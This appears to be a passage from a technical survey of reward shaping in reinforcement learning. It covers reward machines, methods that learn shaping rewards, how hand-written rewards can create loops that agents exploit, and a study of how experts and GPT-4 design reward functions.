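| Machine state | Done so far | At the coffee | At the mail | At the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Nothing | Go to u₁ | Go to u₂ | Stay |
| u₁ | Coffee | Stay | Go to u₃ | Stay |
| u₂ | Mail | Go to u₃ | Stay | Stay |
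| u₃ | Both | Stay | Stay | Go to u₄, reward 1 |
| u₄ | Task complete | – | – | – |

In the 27-step episode described earlier, the machine moves to u₁ at step 9, to u₃ at step 15 and to u₄ at step 27, when the agent receives its only reward.

The learning algorithm estimates a value Q(s, u, a) for each action a in each pair of position s and machine state u. On the usual grid of 12 by 9 squares, with four actions and four unfinished machine states, that makes 1,728 values, compared with 432 without machine states. When the agent is next to the office in u₃, stepping in is worth 1. In u₀, if the agent would need another 30 steps to fetch both items and come back, the same step is worth 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. Without the machine state, the algorithm would have to use one value for both situations.

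The machine also lets the algorithm learn more from each move. If a step onto the coffee square takes the agent from u₀ to u₁, the algorithm can compute that the same step would have led from u₂ to u₃, and update both values. When *RECREG* left out these counterfactual experiences, its agents learned much more slowly.

This machine has no bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly. Even if the designer added a bonus of 0.1 to the transition from u₀ to u₁, the agent could collect it only once per episode, because no transition leads back to u₀. If the agent could drop the coffee, the machine would need a transition back to u₀, and the agent could then collect the bonus repeatedly, as with the key in Metoyer's experiment.

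### Separating the memory from the reward

In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2021), Camacho, Varley and colleagues tested how much of a reward machine's benefit comes from its memory. They trained a simulated robot arm to move blocks using only camera images. People wrote detectors for facts such as whether the gripper held a block, and an algorithm built the machine from demonstrations. Each combination of facts in the demonstrations became a machine state, and the algorithm connected the states that followed one another.

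The dense reward was a difference of potentials, with Φ = γᵈ, where d is the number of moves from the machine state to the goal. A move towards the goal earns γ × γᵈ⁻¹ − γᵈ = 0, while staying in place or moving away earns a negative reward, so the total reward around any loop is negative. The goal has a potential of 1, which replaces a separate reward for success.

The researchers gave one agent both the dense reward and the current machine state, a second the dense reward without the machine state, and a third the machine state with a reward only at the goal. In the longest task, the arm had to put three coloured blocks in their own bins. The first agent learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps, while the second needed 10,000 to reach an acceptable success rate. The third never learned a good policy.

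The second agent's difficulty was even clearer in a task with two identical red blocks, where the arm had to pick up one and place it on the other. With both blocks on the table and γ = 0.7, picking is worth 0 and placing −0.147. The agent with the machine state estimated −0.021 and −0.152, while the agent without it estimated −0.073 and −0.090, barely distinguishing the two actions. The agent without the machine state also sometimes tried to pick up a block while already holding one. It lost 0.21 each time, so reward does not explain the mistake. When the researchers made the blocks change colour whenever the gripper held one, the dense reward alone worked as well as the full machine.

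Camacho and colleagues compared a reward machine with ordinary shaping, using the same reward for both so that they wouldn't credit the reward for an improvement that came from the machine's memory. An agent couldn't increase its total reward by looping in either version, so their results don't show whether a reward machine prevents reward cycles.

### Inferring the machine from experience

JIRP, the method that infers machines for office tasks while the agent learns, starts with a guessed machine and corrects it. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes the procedure that such methods share. The algorithm records each episode as a list of labels, leaving out unlabelled steps and immediate repeats. An episode is a counterexample if the agent completes the task but the machine has not reached its success state, or if the machine reaches that state too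 early. The algorithm then infers a new machine that fits every episode so far.

JIRP looks for the smallest machine that fits the agent's episodes. DeepSynth, a method from 2021, also builds an automaton from episodes and uses it to guide learning. Han and colleagues found that JIRP generally learned better when the only reward was a success signal at the end of the episode, while DeepSynth generally learned better when the rewards were more varied.

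Suppose an agent in the office task has completed two episodes. In one, it went straight to the office and received no reward. In the other, it fetched the coffee, then the mail, and received a reward of 1 at the office. The smallest machines that fit both episodes have only two unfinished states. One of these machines requires only the coffee and the other only the mail, and both are wrong. An agent that follows the mail-only machine will deliver the mail and receive no reward, which produces a counterexample. Once the agent has also failed with only the coffee, one of the smallest machines that fit all the episodes requires the coffee first and the mail second.

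This machine leads to success but is only partly right, because it omits the option of fetching the mail first. If the agent keeps to the route it knows, it may never produce the counterexample needed to correct the machine. It will then take a longer route than necessary whenever it starts near the mail. Han and colleagues warn that in harder tasks, a partial or inaccurate machine can prevent the agent from learning the task.

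More computing time cannot replace missing episodes, and the search is hard even with good data. An algorithm can easily find some machine that fits by storing every episode as a separate branch of a tree. But Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest one is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. With four states and three labels, there are 4¹², or about 17 million, ways to connect the states. A task with four packages and an office needs 16 unfinished states and five labels, which gives 16⁸⁰, or about 10⁹⁶, possibilities. Practical methods rule out most of these without checking each one.

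Unreliable labels make it harder to recognise a counterexample. *Robust Reward Machine Learning* gives the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time. Only 2 of the 108 squares have coffee, so when the sensor reports coffee, there is only a 65% chance that the square has it. The paper's method, Prob-IRM, therefore tracks a probability for each machine state and infers a new machine only when the average error over many episodes is too high. It also generates artificial episodes from the current machine, so that new machines still include valid routes that the agent has stopped using.

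Agents using Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents with hand-written reward machines. This suggests that the machines can be learned instead of written by hand, but the comparison measured task performance, not whether agents looped to collect reward.

Prob-IRM also shows how an automatically computed potential can go wrong. It sets the potential of each machine state to the number of states minus the fewest transitions to success. In the paper's example, the coffee-only machine has a direct transition from the start to success, to cover the case where one square contains both the coffee and the office. The potential is therefore 3 before and after the agent picks up the coffee. At γ = 0.9, the agent's shaping reward for picking it up is 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, the same as for a step that achieves nothing. The formula also gives the failure state an extremely negative potential, although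 policy invariance requires the potential to be zero whenever an episode ends.

Even a well-chosen potential on machine states changes only when the agent completes a subtask. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that this gives no guidance to a robot that almost never picks up a box by chance. In their system, a person supplies the machine, which specifies the order of the subtasks. An algorithm learns from 350 labelled trajectories to detect subtasks and to estimate how close the robot is to completing the next one, and this estimate provides the potential.

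### Learning the order without a machine

Han and colleagues' method, Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks (ALCS), uses two policies instead of inferring a machine. At every step, the high-level policy chooses a subtask, such as fetching the mail, and the low-level policy chooses a move towards completing it.

The low-level policy receives a reward of 1 when it completes the chosen subtask and 0 otherwise. Its learning rule treats completion as the end of an episode, so the value of reaching the coffee never includes the reward for reaching it again. Each move trains the policy for every subtask. For example, a step onto the coffee square counts as a success for "coffee" and as an ordinary step for "mail" and "office".

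The high-level policy learns only from the task reward and bases its choice on the agent's position and the sequence of subtasks completed so far, such as "coffee, mail". This sequence serves the same purpose as the machine state but keeps more detail. If each subtask can appear only once, three subtasks allow 16 sequences, compared with four unfinished machine states, and five allow 326, compared with 16 states. ALCS avoids the hard search for a small machine, but it has to learn separately what to do after "coffee, mail" and after "mail, coffee", even though the next step is the same.

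Using two policies makes it harder to assign credit for rewards. Suppose the high-level policy chooses the office, and the agent happens to cross the coffee square on the way. The agent needs the coffee to earn the later reward, but the high-level policy would not learn the coffee's value because it never chose it. ALCS therefore rewrites the record as if the policy had chosen whichever subtask the agent completed next. In the 27-step episode, it records "coffee" as the choice until the agent reaches the coffee, then "mail" until it reaches the mail, and "office" for the rest.

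This relabelling leaves out some failures because, according to the published algorithm, steps after the last completed subtask never enter the high-level policy's training data. If an agent fetches the coffee and then wanders until the episode cap, that policy trains only on the steps up to getting the coffee. Han and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether ALCS always converges.

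### Eight tasks and six competitors

The researchers tested ALCS in the office and in a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft with a larger state space. The reward was 1 for success in every task except Bonus.

| Task | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Coffee | Fetch coffee, then go to the office |
| Coffee & Mail | Fetch both in any order, then go to the office |
| Collecting | Fetch four packages in any order, then go to the office |
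| Bonus | Same as Collecting, but with partial credit |
| Plant | Get wood, then use the toolshed |
| Bridge | Get iron and wood in any order, then use the factory |
| Bed | Get wood, use the toolshed, get grass, use the workbench; the grass can come earlier |
| Gem | Get wood, use the workbench, get iron, use the toolshed, use the axe; the iron can come earlier |

They compared it with JIRP, DeepSynth and four methods that do not infer a machine. Two were hierarchical methods, one that kept to its chosen subtask until it was complete and one that could switch at any step. The third, hindsight experience replay, trained a policy to reach each subtask as a goal. The last was ordinary Q-learning, which did not use the subtasks.

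ALCS learned faster than all six competitors on every task except Coffee, where JIRP did better. This would be expected if the main obstacle is inferring a machine, since the machine for Coffee is small and the agent can easily find the episodes it needs. In Collecting, which requires a much larger machine, all six failed completely.

Han and colleagues ran each method 20 times. The ranges on their learning curves exclude the two best and two worst runs, so a method could fail in up to 10% of runs without affecting the range. Even without those runs, ALCS was less consistent on Bed than on Bridge, and least consistent on Gem.

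The researchers also tested ALCS on the four office tasks with one part removed at a time. When it no longer used each move to train every subtask, it did worse on all four tasks and learned nothing in Collecting. Without the sequence of completed subtasks, it could not choose the best next subtask. Without relabelling, it struggled even in Coffee, because the agent often picked up the coffee while heading for the office.

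These results support the design of ALCS, but they cannot show whether it avoids the reward cycles that hand-designed rewards can create. ALCS and the five competitors that used subtasks all received the same subtasks and the same detector, which reported a subtask only the first time the agent completed it in an episode. These agents therefore could not get another label by stepping off the coffee square and back on. The experiment also included no agent with a hand-tuned shaping reward or a hand-written reward machine.

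### One package or all four

The Bonus task comes closest to showing a hand-written reward misleading agents. An agent that reaches the office receives 1 point for each package it has, plus 5 more if it has all four, so a full delivery is worth 9 points and a single package is worth 1. The competing methods learned to collect individual packages, while ALCS learned to collect all four.

The agents were diverted but not looping. They received the points at the office, and a single package brought 1 point no matter how long an agent spent near it. If a delivery ends the episode, as it does in the machine for Coffee & Mail, they also could not deliver the same package again.

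Whether stopping at one package is a mistake depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a full delivery is worth more than a single package even if it arrives up to 218 steps later, so the competitors failed to find a much better policy. At γ = 0.9, the limit is 20 steps, and a tour of all four corners of the office could easily take longer. Collecting a single package could then be the best policy, in which case the designer would need to increase the bonus for collecting all four.

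ALCS learned from the same hand-written points as its competitors, so it succeeded because of how it learned, not because it had a better reward. JIRP and DeepSynth also learn the structure of the task, and the points diverted them too. The partial credit did help the competitors learn something, whereas they had learned nothing in Collecting, where only a full delivery earned a reward. By the definitions used here, the points were part of the task reward, not an added shaping reward, so an agent that delivered one package had done a small part of what the designers asked for.

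### When the agent is meant to go round

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on tasks that require a loop, such as repeatedly visiting a red, a yellow and a green region while avoiding a blue one. A person writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen over time. Software turns this rule into an automaton much like a reward machine, except that the agent must keep returning to the success state.

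The CyclER method divides a reward of 1 equally among the transitions in one circuit of the automaton. The agent can earn each transition's share only once until it reaches the success state, and then all the shares become available again. An agent that moves back and forth between red and green soon stops earning reward, while one that keeps completing the circuit earns 1 per circuit. The agent observes which transitions it has already used, so its state contains the record needed for one-time rewards.

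If the regions can be visited in several orders, the algorithm rewards the agent after it acts, based on the circuit on which it made the most progress. For example, an agent that visits red and then green gets two thirds of the reward for a circuit with three separate visits. It would get only half under a shorter circuit that requires visiting yellow and green at the same time, so the algorithm uses the three-visit circuit.

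Two of the three environments, one with coloured regions and one with buttons to press, also gave a separate, repeatable reward for entering small bonus regions. The table shows averages for these two environments.

| Training | Regions: visits to success state | Regions: bonus reward | Buttons: visits to success state | Buttons: bonus reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 | 45.3 | 2.6 | 30.4 |
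| No shaping | 0.0 | 103.4 | 0.0 | 118.8 |
| No shaping, no bonus | 0.8 | 30.8 | 0.6 | 13.2 |

Without shaping, agents pursued the repeatable bonus reward and never completed the task. They collected far more bonus reward than agents with shaping, although their totals varied widely. Adding a shaping reward led agents to complete the task, but only when its weight was large enough. In the environment with coloured regions, agents never completed a circuit at weights of 100 or 200, but averaged two circuits at 300. Shah and colleagues also tested two older shaping methods based on temporal logic, in the buttons environment and the third one. Agents increased those shaping rewards but never completed the task.

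*RECREG* borrowed the idea for a safety rule, using an automaton that tracks how close the agent is to breaking the rule. It computed two potentials automatically and, for each, added the changes in potential to the cost that the agents were minimising. The first potential was an estimate of each automaton state's value, made with a lower discount factor than usual. As already described, this led one algorithm to a worse policy and the other to behaviour that was safe but earned nothing. The second, based on CyclER, counted the transitions needed to return to the automaton's starting state, and it improved both algorithms.

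The paper attributes the second algorithm's collapse to the delicate balance between its penalty for unsafe behaviour and its reward for the task. A mismatch in discounting may also have affected *RECREG*'s own method, whose safety policy does not discount costs until a violation occurs. If the γ in the shaping term was below 1, the potentials would not have cancelled exactly. This mismatch can't fully explain the result, though, because the potential that helped used the same formula. The comparison covers only one grid world, but it shows that two potentials computed automatically from the same automaton can have opposite effects on learning.

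## Experiments that learn the shaping reward itself

The potentials in *RECREG* followed a fixed formula, and nothing in training checked whether they helped. An algorithm can instead adjust the shaping reward when the agent that trains on it does badly at the task. This should also discourage loops, because an agent that keeps looping earns little task reward.

### Training the reward and the policy together

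Methods of this kind have two levels. An inner loop trains the policy on the task reward plus the shaping reward. An outer loop adjusts the shaping reward so that the resulting policy earns more task reward. Let φ stand for the adjustable numbers in the shaping reward F_φ, and let J(π, R) be the expected return of policy π under reward R. The problem is then to

maximise J(π_φ, R) over φ, where π_φ is the policy with the highest J(π, R + F_φ)

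The outer loop needs to know how a small change in φ would change the task return. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, the chain rule gives

dJ/dφ = dJ/dθ × dθ/dφ

The first factor is the ordinary policy gradient for the task reward, which many algorithms already compute. The second is harder to compute because it describes how training would have turned out under slightly different rewards. Computing it exactly would require retraining the policy for each small change in φ or differentiating through the whole training run. With 10,000 policy parameters and 1,000 reward parameters, this factor has 10 million entries, which change with every update.

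In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried three approximations. The first, which needs the least computation, gives the policy the current shaping weights as an extra input, so the algorithm can compute directly how the policy responds to them. The second considers only the latest policy update. Raising the reward for a step makes the actions that led to it more likely, so the outer loop raises that reward if those actions increase the task return and lowers it if they reduce the return. The third also carries forward the effects of earlier updates.

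A severe reward cycle can leave the outer loop with no signal for correcting the shaping reward. Suppose the agent in the office task can collect the coffee bonus repeatedly, and it steps on and off the coffee square until the cap ends the episode. Every episode then has a task return of 0, so the estimate of dJ/dθ is also 0 and the coffee bonus does not change. The outer loop can correct the bonus only if the agent still reaches the office occasionally.

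### Learning how far to trust a hand-written reward

Hu and colleagues keep the shaping reward that a person wrote and learn a weight z for each state and action:

R′ = R + z(s, a)F(s, a)

A weight of 1 leaves the shaping reward as it is, 0 removes it, and a negative weight reverses it. All weights start at 1.

They first tested this on cart-pole with a helpful reward. The task reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise, and episodes stopped after 200 steps. The shaping reward was 0.1 for pushing the cart towards the side the pole was leaning. When agents chose from a fixed set of pushes, those without shaping kept the pole up for about 170 steps, and those with shaping for nearly 200. When agents could choose any force, the two more accurate approximations raised the average weight to 1.5 and 1.8.

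The researchers then reversed the advice, giving the agent −0.1 whenever the pole moved closer to upright. Agents that received this reward directly did badly throughout training, and so did agents that used dynamic potential-based advice, the method with the faulty proof. With learned weights and a free choice of force, the approximation that needs the least computation reached 130 steps and the other two reached about 180, close to the result without shaping. With a fixed set of pushes, the same two approximations did better than agents without shaping.

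The learned weights had become negative. A weight of −1 turns the penalty for righting the pole into a bonus of 0.1, which is almost the original helpful reward. When the researchers trained new agents with the saved weights, those agents learned faster and reached better policies than agents without shaping.

This experiment comes closest, of those published, to testing whether an algorithm can correct a bad hand-designed reward. But the correction was easy, because the reward was always wrong and therefore as informative as one that was always right. Learning was faster with a single weight for all states than with a separate weight for each state. When Hu and colleagues made the reward helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for a pole leaning left, a single weight was no longer enough, and the state-by-state weights did best.

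They also tried random shaping rewards between −1 and 1. The outer loop reduced the harm from shaping but did not remove it. The learned weights beat the other shaping methods, but with a fixed set of pushes, agents using them reached only 150 steps, compared with 170 for agents without shaping.

None of these rewards led the agent into a loop that kept it from finishing. Cart-pole episodes are meant to last, and the harmful reward was a misplaced penalty. Learned weights would also have trouble with the bicycle. Its shaping reward was 0 for riding away from the goal, and any weight times 0 is 0, so the outer loop could not add the missing penalty. It could only shrink or reverse the reward for riding towards the goal.

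### A second agent that places the rewards

*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROSA, a method that needs no hand-written shaping reward. ROSA trains two agents at once. The Controller learns the task, while the Shaper decides in each state whether to switch on a shaping reward and how large to make it. The Shaper receives the same reward as the Controller, plus a bonus when the Controller visits unfamiliar states, minus a penalty each time the Shaper switches on a shaping reward.

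If the Shaper picks the number aₜ at step t, the Controller receives

F = aₜ − aₜ₋₁/γ

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on one step is followed by a penalty of about 1.01 on the next, and the two cancel after discounting. The Shaper's numbers therefore act as potentials. They must be 0 at the start and end of every stretch in which the shaping reward is on, so the shaping reward adds nothing to the return over a complete stretch, and the agent gains nothing extra by looping within it.

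Mguni and colleagues conclude that ROSA leaves the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma credits ROSA only with a proof that training converges under the assumptions of its two-agent game.

One experiment used a maze with two goals, a nearer one with a reward of 0.5 and a harder one with a reward of 1. Reaching either goal ended the episode, so an agent could not exploit the nearer one repeatedly. At γ = 0.99, the harder goal is the better choice unless it takes at least 69 more steps to reach. Early in training, the Controller went to the nearer goal more and more often. Later it went there less often and reached the harder goal more often, and a map of the shaping rewards showed that the Shaper had placed them along the path to the harder goal. The test resembles the office task with four packages, where most methods settled for one.

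In a second maze, the agent had to find the gateway between two rooms. ROSA placed rewards around the gateway and solved the maze, while the competing methods failed. A third maze had a large empty area, and a standard novelty bonus, which rewards unfamiliar states, kept drawing the agent into it. ROSA learned to add little reward there. On four harder benchmarks, ROSA clearly beat the best competitor in cart-pole and the video game Gravitar, and roughly matched it in Solaris and Super Mario.

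ROSA still needs a person to set the cost of switching on a shaping reward. In a 25-by-25 grid, it worked well only when this cost was between about 0.01 and 0.1. The experiments measured task return and, in the two-goal maze, the share of episodes that reached each goal. Those shares would show whether an agent failed to reach either goal, but not whether it was circling.

### When a learned reward makes learning worse

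An outer loop has nothing to work with until the agent first earns some task reward. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, therefore combine a learned reward with a novelty bonus:

R′ = R + F_φ(s, a) + B(s)

The bonus B falls roughly with the square root of the number of visits to a state. The learned part, F_φ, rises for actions that have led to more task reward than the agent's average in that state. This update doesn't need the policy's gradient, so it also works with algorithms that learn action values.

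They analysed a simplified agent on a line of states with the goal at the right end. For 20 states to the right of the start and 40 to the left, their formulas give the following numbers of steps to learn the best policy:

| Extra reward | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| None | At least 524,288 on average |
| Learned reward only | At least 524,288 on average |
| Novelty bonus only | 1,240 |
| Both | At most 62 |

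The learned reward is useless on its own because it cannot change until the agent first succeeds. Once the novelty bonus has led the agent to the goal, the learned reward can guide the agent back to it, so the agent no longer needs to explore.

Devidze and colleagues then trained agents on a line like this one, in a grid of four rooms, and in a task where the agent had to pick the correct key out of ten and carry it to a goal. In one version of each, they added distractors that gave a task reward of 0.01, while the real goal gave 1. On the line, the agent received the 0.01 each time it moved left from a certain state, so it could collect this reward repeatedly. In the key task, it received the 0.01 for reaching the goal without the correct key.

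Three methods that learned a reward without a novelty bonus did poorly with distractors on the line. One was the new method with its bonus removed, and the other two were adaptations of earlier methods. In the key task, all three did worse than no shaping. The researchers suggest that the learned rewards made the distractors more attractive. Early in training, the 0.01 from a distractor is more than the agent usually earns, so the outer loop raises the reward for whatever led to it.

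The outer objective therefore discourages a loop only if the agent has already found something that earns more task reward. The full method, with the novelty bonus, did best in all three environments, with and without distractors. The experiments measured only the return on the task reward, so they do not show whether the failed agents circled the distractors or stopped at them.

### A learned list of subtasks and a hand-set cap

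*ELLA*, which caps its bonuses to prevent loops, also learns which subtasks to reward. Its agent follows instructions in a grid world, such as "put a purple ball next to a blue key". A person supplies simpler instructions, such as "go to a purple ball". One classifier is trained in advance to recognise when the agent has completed a simple instruction, using about 15,000 positive and negative examples for each kind of instruction.

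A second classifier learns during training which simple instructions are relevant to each task. At first it treats them all as relevant. After each success, the algorithm lists the simple instructions that the agent completed and keeps those that appear in every successful attempt at the same task. If the task involves moving a red ball, going to the red ball will stay on the list, while an accidental visit to a green box will soon drop out.

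The paper cites the circling bicycle as the reason for the cap. The cap also limits the damage from classifier errors, since the agent can collect a mistaken bonus only once. The designers deduct the bonuses only after a success because otherwise an agent that had never succeeded would gain nothing by completing subtasks.

To keep failed episodes from returning more than the best successful ones, the paper requires

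bonus < γᴴr_H / n

where H is the episode cap, r_H is the reward for finishing on the last step, and n is the number of simple instructions. In one task, the cap is 128 steps, there are 36 simple instructions, and finishing on the last step gives a reward of 2. With γ = 0.99, each bonus has to be below 0.015. If the designer knew that a good agent needs at most 30 steps and can complete no more than five of the instructions, the limit would rise to about 2.3. The size of the bonus therefore still depends on what a person knows about the task.

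*ELLA* learned faster than both an agent without shaping and an earlier language-based method in four of six tasks, with three runs per method. In the fifth, going to the right object was nearly the whole task, so rewarding it made no difference. The gain was small in the sixth, which had more than 1.5 million possible instructions. The agent rarely saw the same instruction twice, and the lists of relevant subtasks grew during training when they should have shrunk. The task reward in these experiments falls as the agent takes longer, so a low score could come from frequent detours or from frequent failures.

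### Learned and hand-written rewards for robot arms

Robotics offers the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reward. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, learn a dense reward, one that gives feedback on nearly every step, from a few yes-or-no tests of which stage the robot has reached. To open a cabinet door, for example, the robot must grasp the handle, open the door far enough and leave it still. For each stage, a classifier learns to distinguish attempts that got past it from attempts that didn't. In stage k, the robot receives

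k + ⅓ tanh(D)

where D is the output of that stage's classifier. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every state in a later stage gives a higher reward than any state in an earlier one.

Mu and colleagues learned these rewards with one set of objects and then used them to train new agents on other objects. For picking and placing, for example, they learned the reward with 74 objects and tested it on about 1,600 others. The learned reward matched the benchmark's hand-written one for picking and placing and for turning taps, but not for opening cabinet doors. Agents trained with only the stage number as their reward had limited success.

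Two older methods for learning rewards had no success on any of the three tasks. One learned from a fixed set of recordings, and agents exploited errors in the reward it learned. The other failed while still learning the reward, probably because it distinguished only success from everything else and so gave little guidance early on.

The learned reward also took much less human work. The benchmark's designers spent over a month on the hand-written cabinet reward, which has more than 100 lines of code and more than 20 numbers to tune. The learned version needed two tests, seven lines of code and one number to tune, because the task's success signal supplied the last test. These figures don't include the 200 demonstrations for the cabinet task, which came from a previously trained agent.

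In its code, the hand-written reward includes up to 1.5 per step for moving the door in the opening direction and very little penalty for letting it swing back, much like the bicycle's reward. But it also subtracts 7 on every step and adds back at most 5.5, so the total is never above −1.5 and no loop can earn a positive reward. While the door is still too far closed, the reward is at most −4.5 per step, so the robot does better to open the door and hold it still, whether or not the episode then ends.

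Unlike the hand-written reward in this comparison, the learned reward contains positive reward cycles. Once the robot has grasped the handle, every step gives more than 0.66, so any loop from there has a positive total reward. Success gives 3 per step and the stage before it gives at most 2.33, so a robot that can remain in the success state should finish. If success ended the episode, the robot would earn more by waiting in the earlier stage. At the γ of 0.8 that Mu and colleagues used, receiving 2.33 forever is worth about 11.7, compared with 3 for finishing.

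*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) presents REDS, a method that needs no stage tests while the agent is training. REDS learns from videos in which each frame is labelled with its subtask. A program labelled the videos for the simulated tasks, and people labelled those for furniture assembly. The trained model infers the current subtask from the camera images.

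REDS is also meant to keep agents from stopping before they finish a task. Kim and colleagues say that when a robot has to attach a table leg, earlier learned rewards often put too much weight on picking up the leg and too little on inserting and tightening it. REDS treats the number of the current subtask as the correct reward and trains a model whose output rises and falls with it. Because a model trained only on expert videos can score an agent's mistakes wrongly, the method repeatedly trains an agent, labels its attempts automatically and adds them to the data.

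Agents trained with REDS learned faster than those trained with other learned rewards, and on some simulated tasks they did better than those trained with the hand-written dense reward. The researchers also used REDS to train a real robot to assemble furniture.

The theoretical guarantee for REDS compares the agent with one that maximises the subtask number. This number rewards being far along, so maximising it can favour waiting. The training measure also does not change when a constant is added to every step's reward, although such a constant can determine whether short or long episodes are best.

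### Judging a reward by results or restricting its form

The main results for all six methods are measures of task performance, not of looping.

| Method | What could prevent a harmful loop |
|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The outer objective |
| Mguni and colleagues | Shaping rewards that cancel, similar to a potential |
| Devidze and colleagues | The outer objective, once the novelty bonus has led the agent to something better |
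| *ELLA* | A cap on each bonus and a deduction after success |
| Mu and colleagues | A higher reward for success than for any earlier stage, if the episode continues |
| Kim and colleagues | No specific safeguard, though training on failed attempts may correct some errors |

Ideally, a shaping method would have both an outer loop that judges the shaping reward by task return and a form that cannot change the best policy. Bahrpeyma found no method that provably has both. Six methods in the survey's comparison adjust shaping according to measured performance, but none has an accepted proof that it exactly preserves the best policy. Six others have such a proof, but they adapt to the agent's experience without checking whether the shaping improves its results.

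Nothing in the theory prevents an outer loop from adjusting a potential, as long as it follows Devlin and Kudenko's rule for potentials that change. Bahrpeyma cites 2023 work by Gupta and colleagues that found potential-based shaping substantially hurt performance in some settings, so checking the results would still be useful.

More recent methods have mostly developed one side or the other. In *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a teacher algorithm changes the weights of several extra rewards as the agent improves. According to Bahrpeyma, it did better than hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle, but it has no proof that the best policy stays the same. Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) instead use the agent's current value estimates as the potential, and report faster learning across a suite of Atari games. Their convergence proof covers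 agents that store values in a table, not the neural networks used for the games.

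## How people and language models write reward functions

Designers usually revise a reward and retrain the agent until it does what they want. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way, and then watched 30 people do the same.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

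The participants were 17 PhD students, a postdoctoral researcher, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates, all from four US research universities. All had worked with reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function.

The agent moves on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. On each step, the reward function gives the agent one of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. All the available algorithms could learn with the score as the reward, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

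Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its score with the best possible score. With the food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed this test. With the two in opposite corners, only 14 did. In total, 16 experts (53%) wrote a reward that failed in at least one layout. The calculation involves no learning agent, so poor training can't explain these failures.

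Most experts (83%) ranked the four situations from worst to best and chose numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add the numbers up. One expert who ranked them submitted this reward:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed, but thirsty | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 |

Each number looks reasonable on its own, but together they make drinking forever the best policy. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects about 0.3 on every step. The food can be nine steps away, and an agent that sets off for it has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there before it is thirsty again. If it gets thirsty on the way, it is both hungry and thirsty, and loses 1 on each step back to the water.

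Another expert warned of this trap, in which the agent collects rewards at the water instead of looking for food. Yet under that expert's own reward function, staying hungry and continuing to drink was still the best strategy when the food was in the opposite corner.

Booth and colleagues did not count how many of the 16 faulty rewards had this problem. But they name the neglect of accumulation as the main cause of faulty rewards, and both of the faulty submissions they describe keep the agent at the water. In one sense, every reward in the study was repeatable, including the correct ones, because the agent received a reward value on every step and the task was to keep eating. The format did not allow a one-time bonus or a difference of potentials, so we can't tell from the study whether experts would have chosen one. The episodes also had a fixed length, so a faulty reward could not make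 them longer.

The study also looked for rewards that suited only one learning algorithm. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did clearly better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, agents trained on the rejected reward were fed for about 28 steps per episode, compared with 0.2 for agents trained on the submitted one. The threshold was low, though, because an expert was counted if any rejected reward had an advantage of four steps per episode with any of the three algorithms.

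Booth and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a larger computer experiment, in which they trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. When they changed γ from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one (0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). A hand-written reward that does badly in someone else's experiment may therefore have suited the settings its designer used. Booth and colleagues recommend writing one reward to define the task and another as a setting of the learning algorithm, which is the same separation as between R and R + F.

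### Giving the trial and error to a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated this process with GPT-4. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward function removed, and writes 16 reward functions in Python. The system trains an agent on each, scores the agents on the task itself and picks the best function. GPT-4 then receives this function, with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revisions. Each search has five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so GPT-4 wrote 400 reward functions for each task.

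This is an outer loop like those in the previous section, except that a language model edits the reward function instead of a gradient updating it. The loop can still make progress when every agent scores zero, because the model also receives the individual reward terms and can use them to predict which one is causing the problem.

The test compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who had built the tasks, across 29 simulated tasks and 10 kinds of robot. Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on 24 tasks (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The benchmarks' designers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to make the human rewards work, which favoured those rewards. But Eureka selected its rewards using the same score that decided the comparison. The human designers presumably used some trial and error too, but nobody recorded how much.

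Later systems keep Eureka's basic loop but change how it searches. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores every reward function in a tree, so the model can return to an earlier branch or combine parts of several good functions. It did better than earlier language-model methods across 17 tasks. *R²E* (October 2026) points out that when one of Eureka's rounds makes the rewards worse, the model still builds on that round and ignores the better rewards before it. R²E keeps a permanent pool of the best rewards and divides the work among specialised roles.

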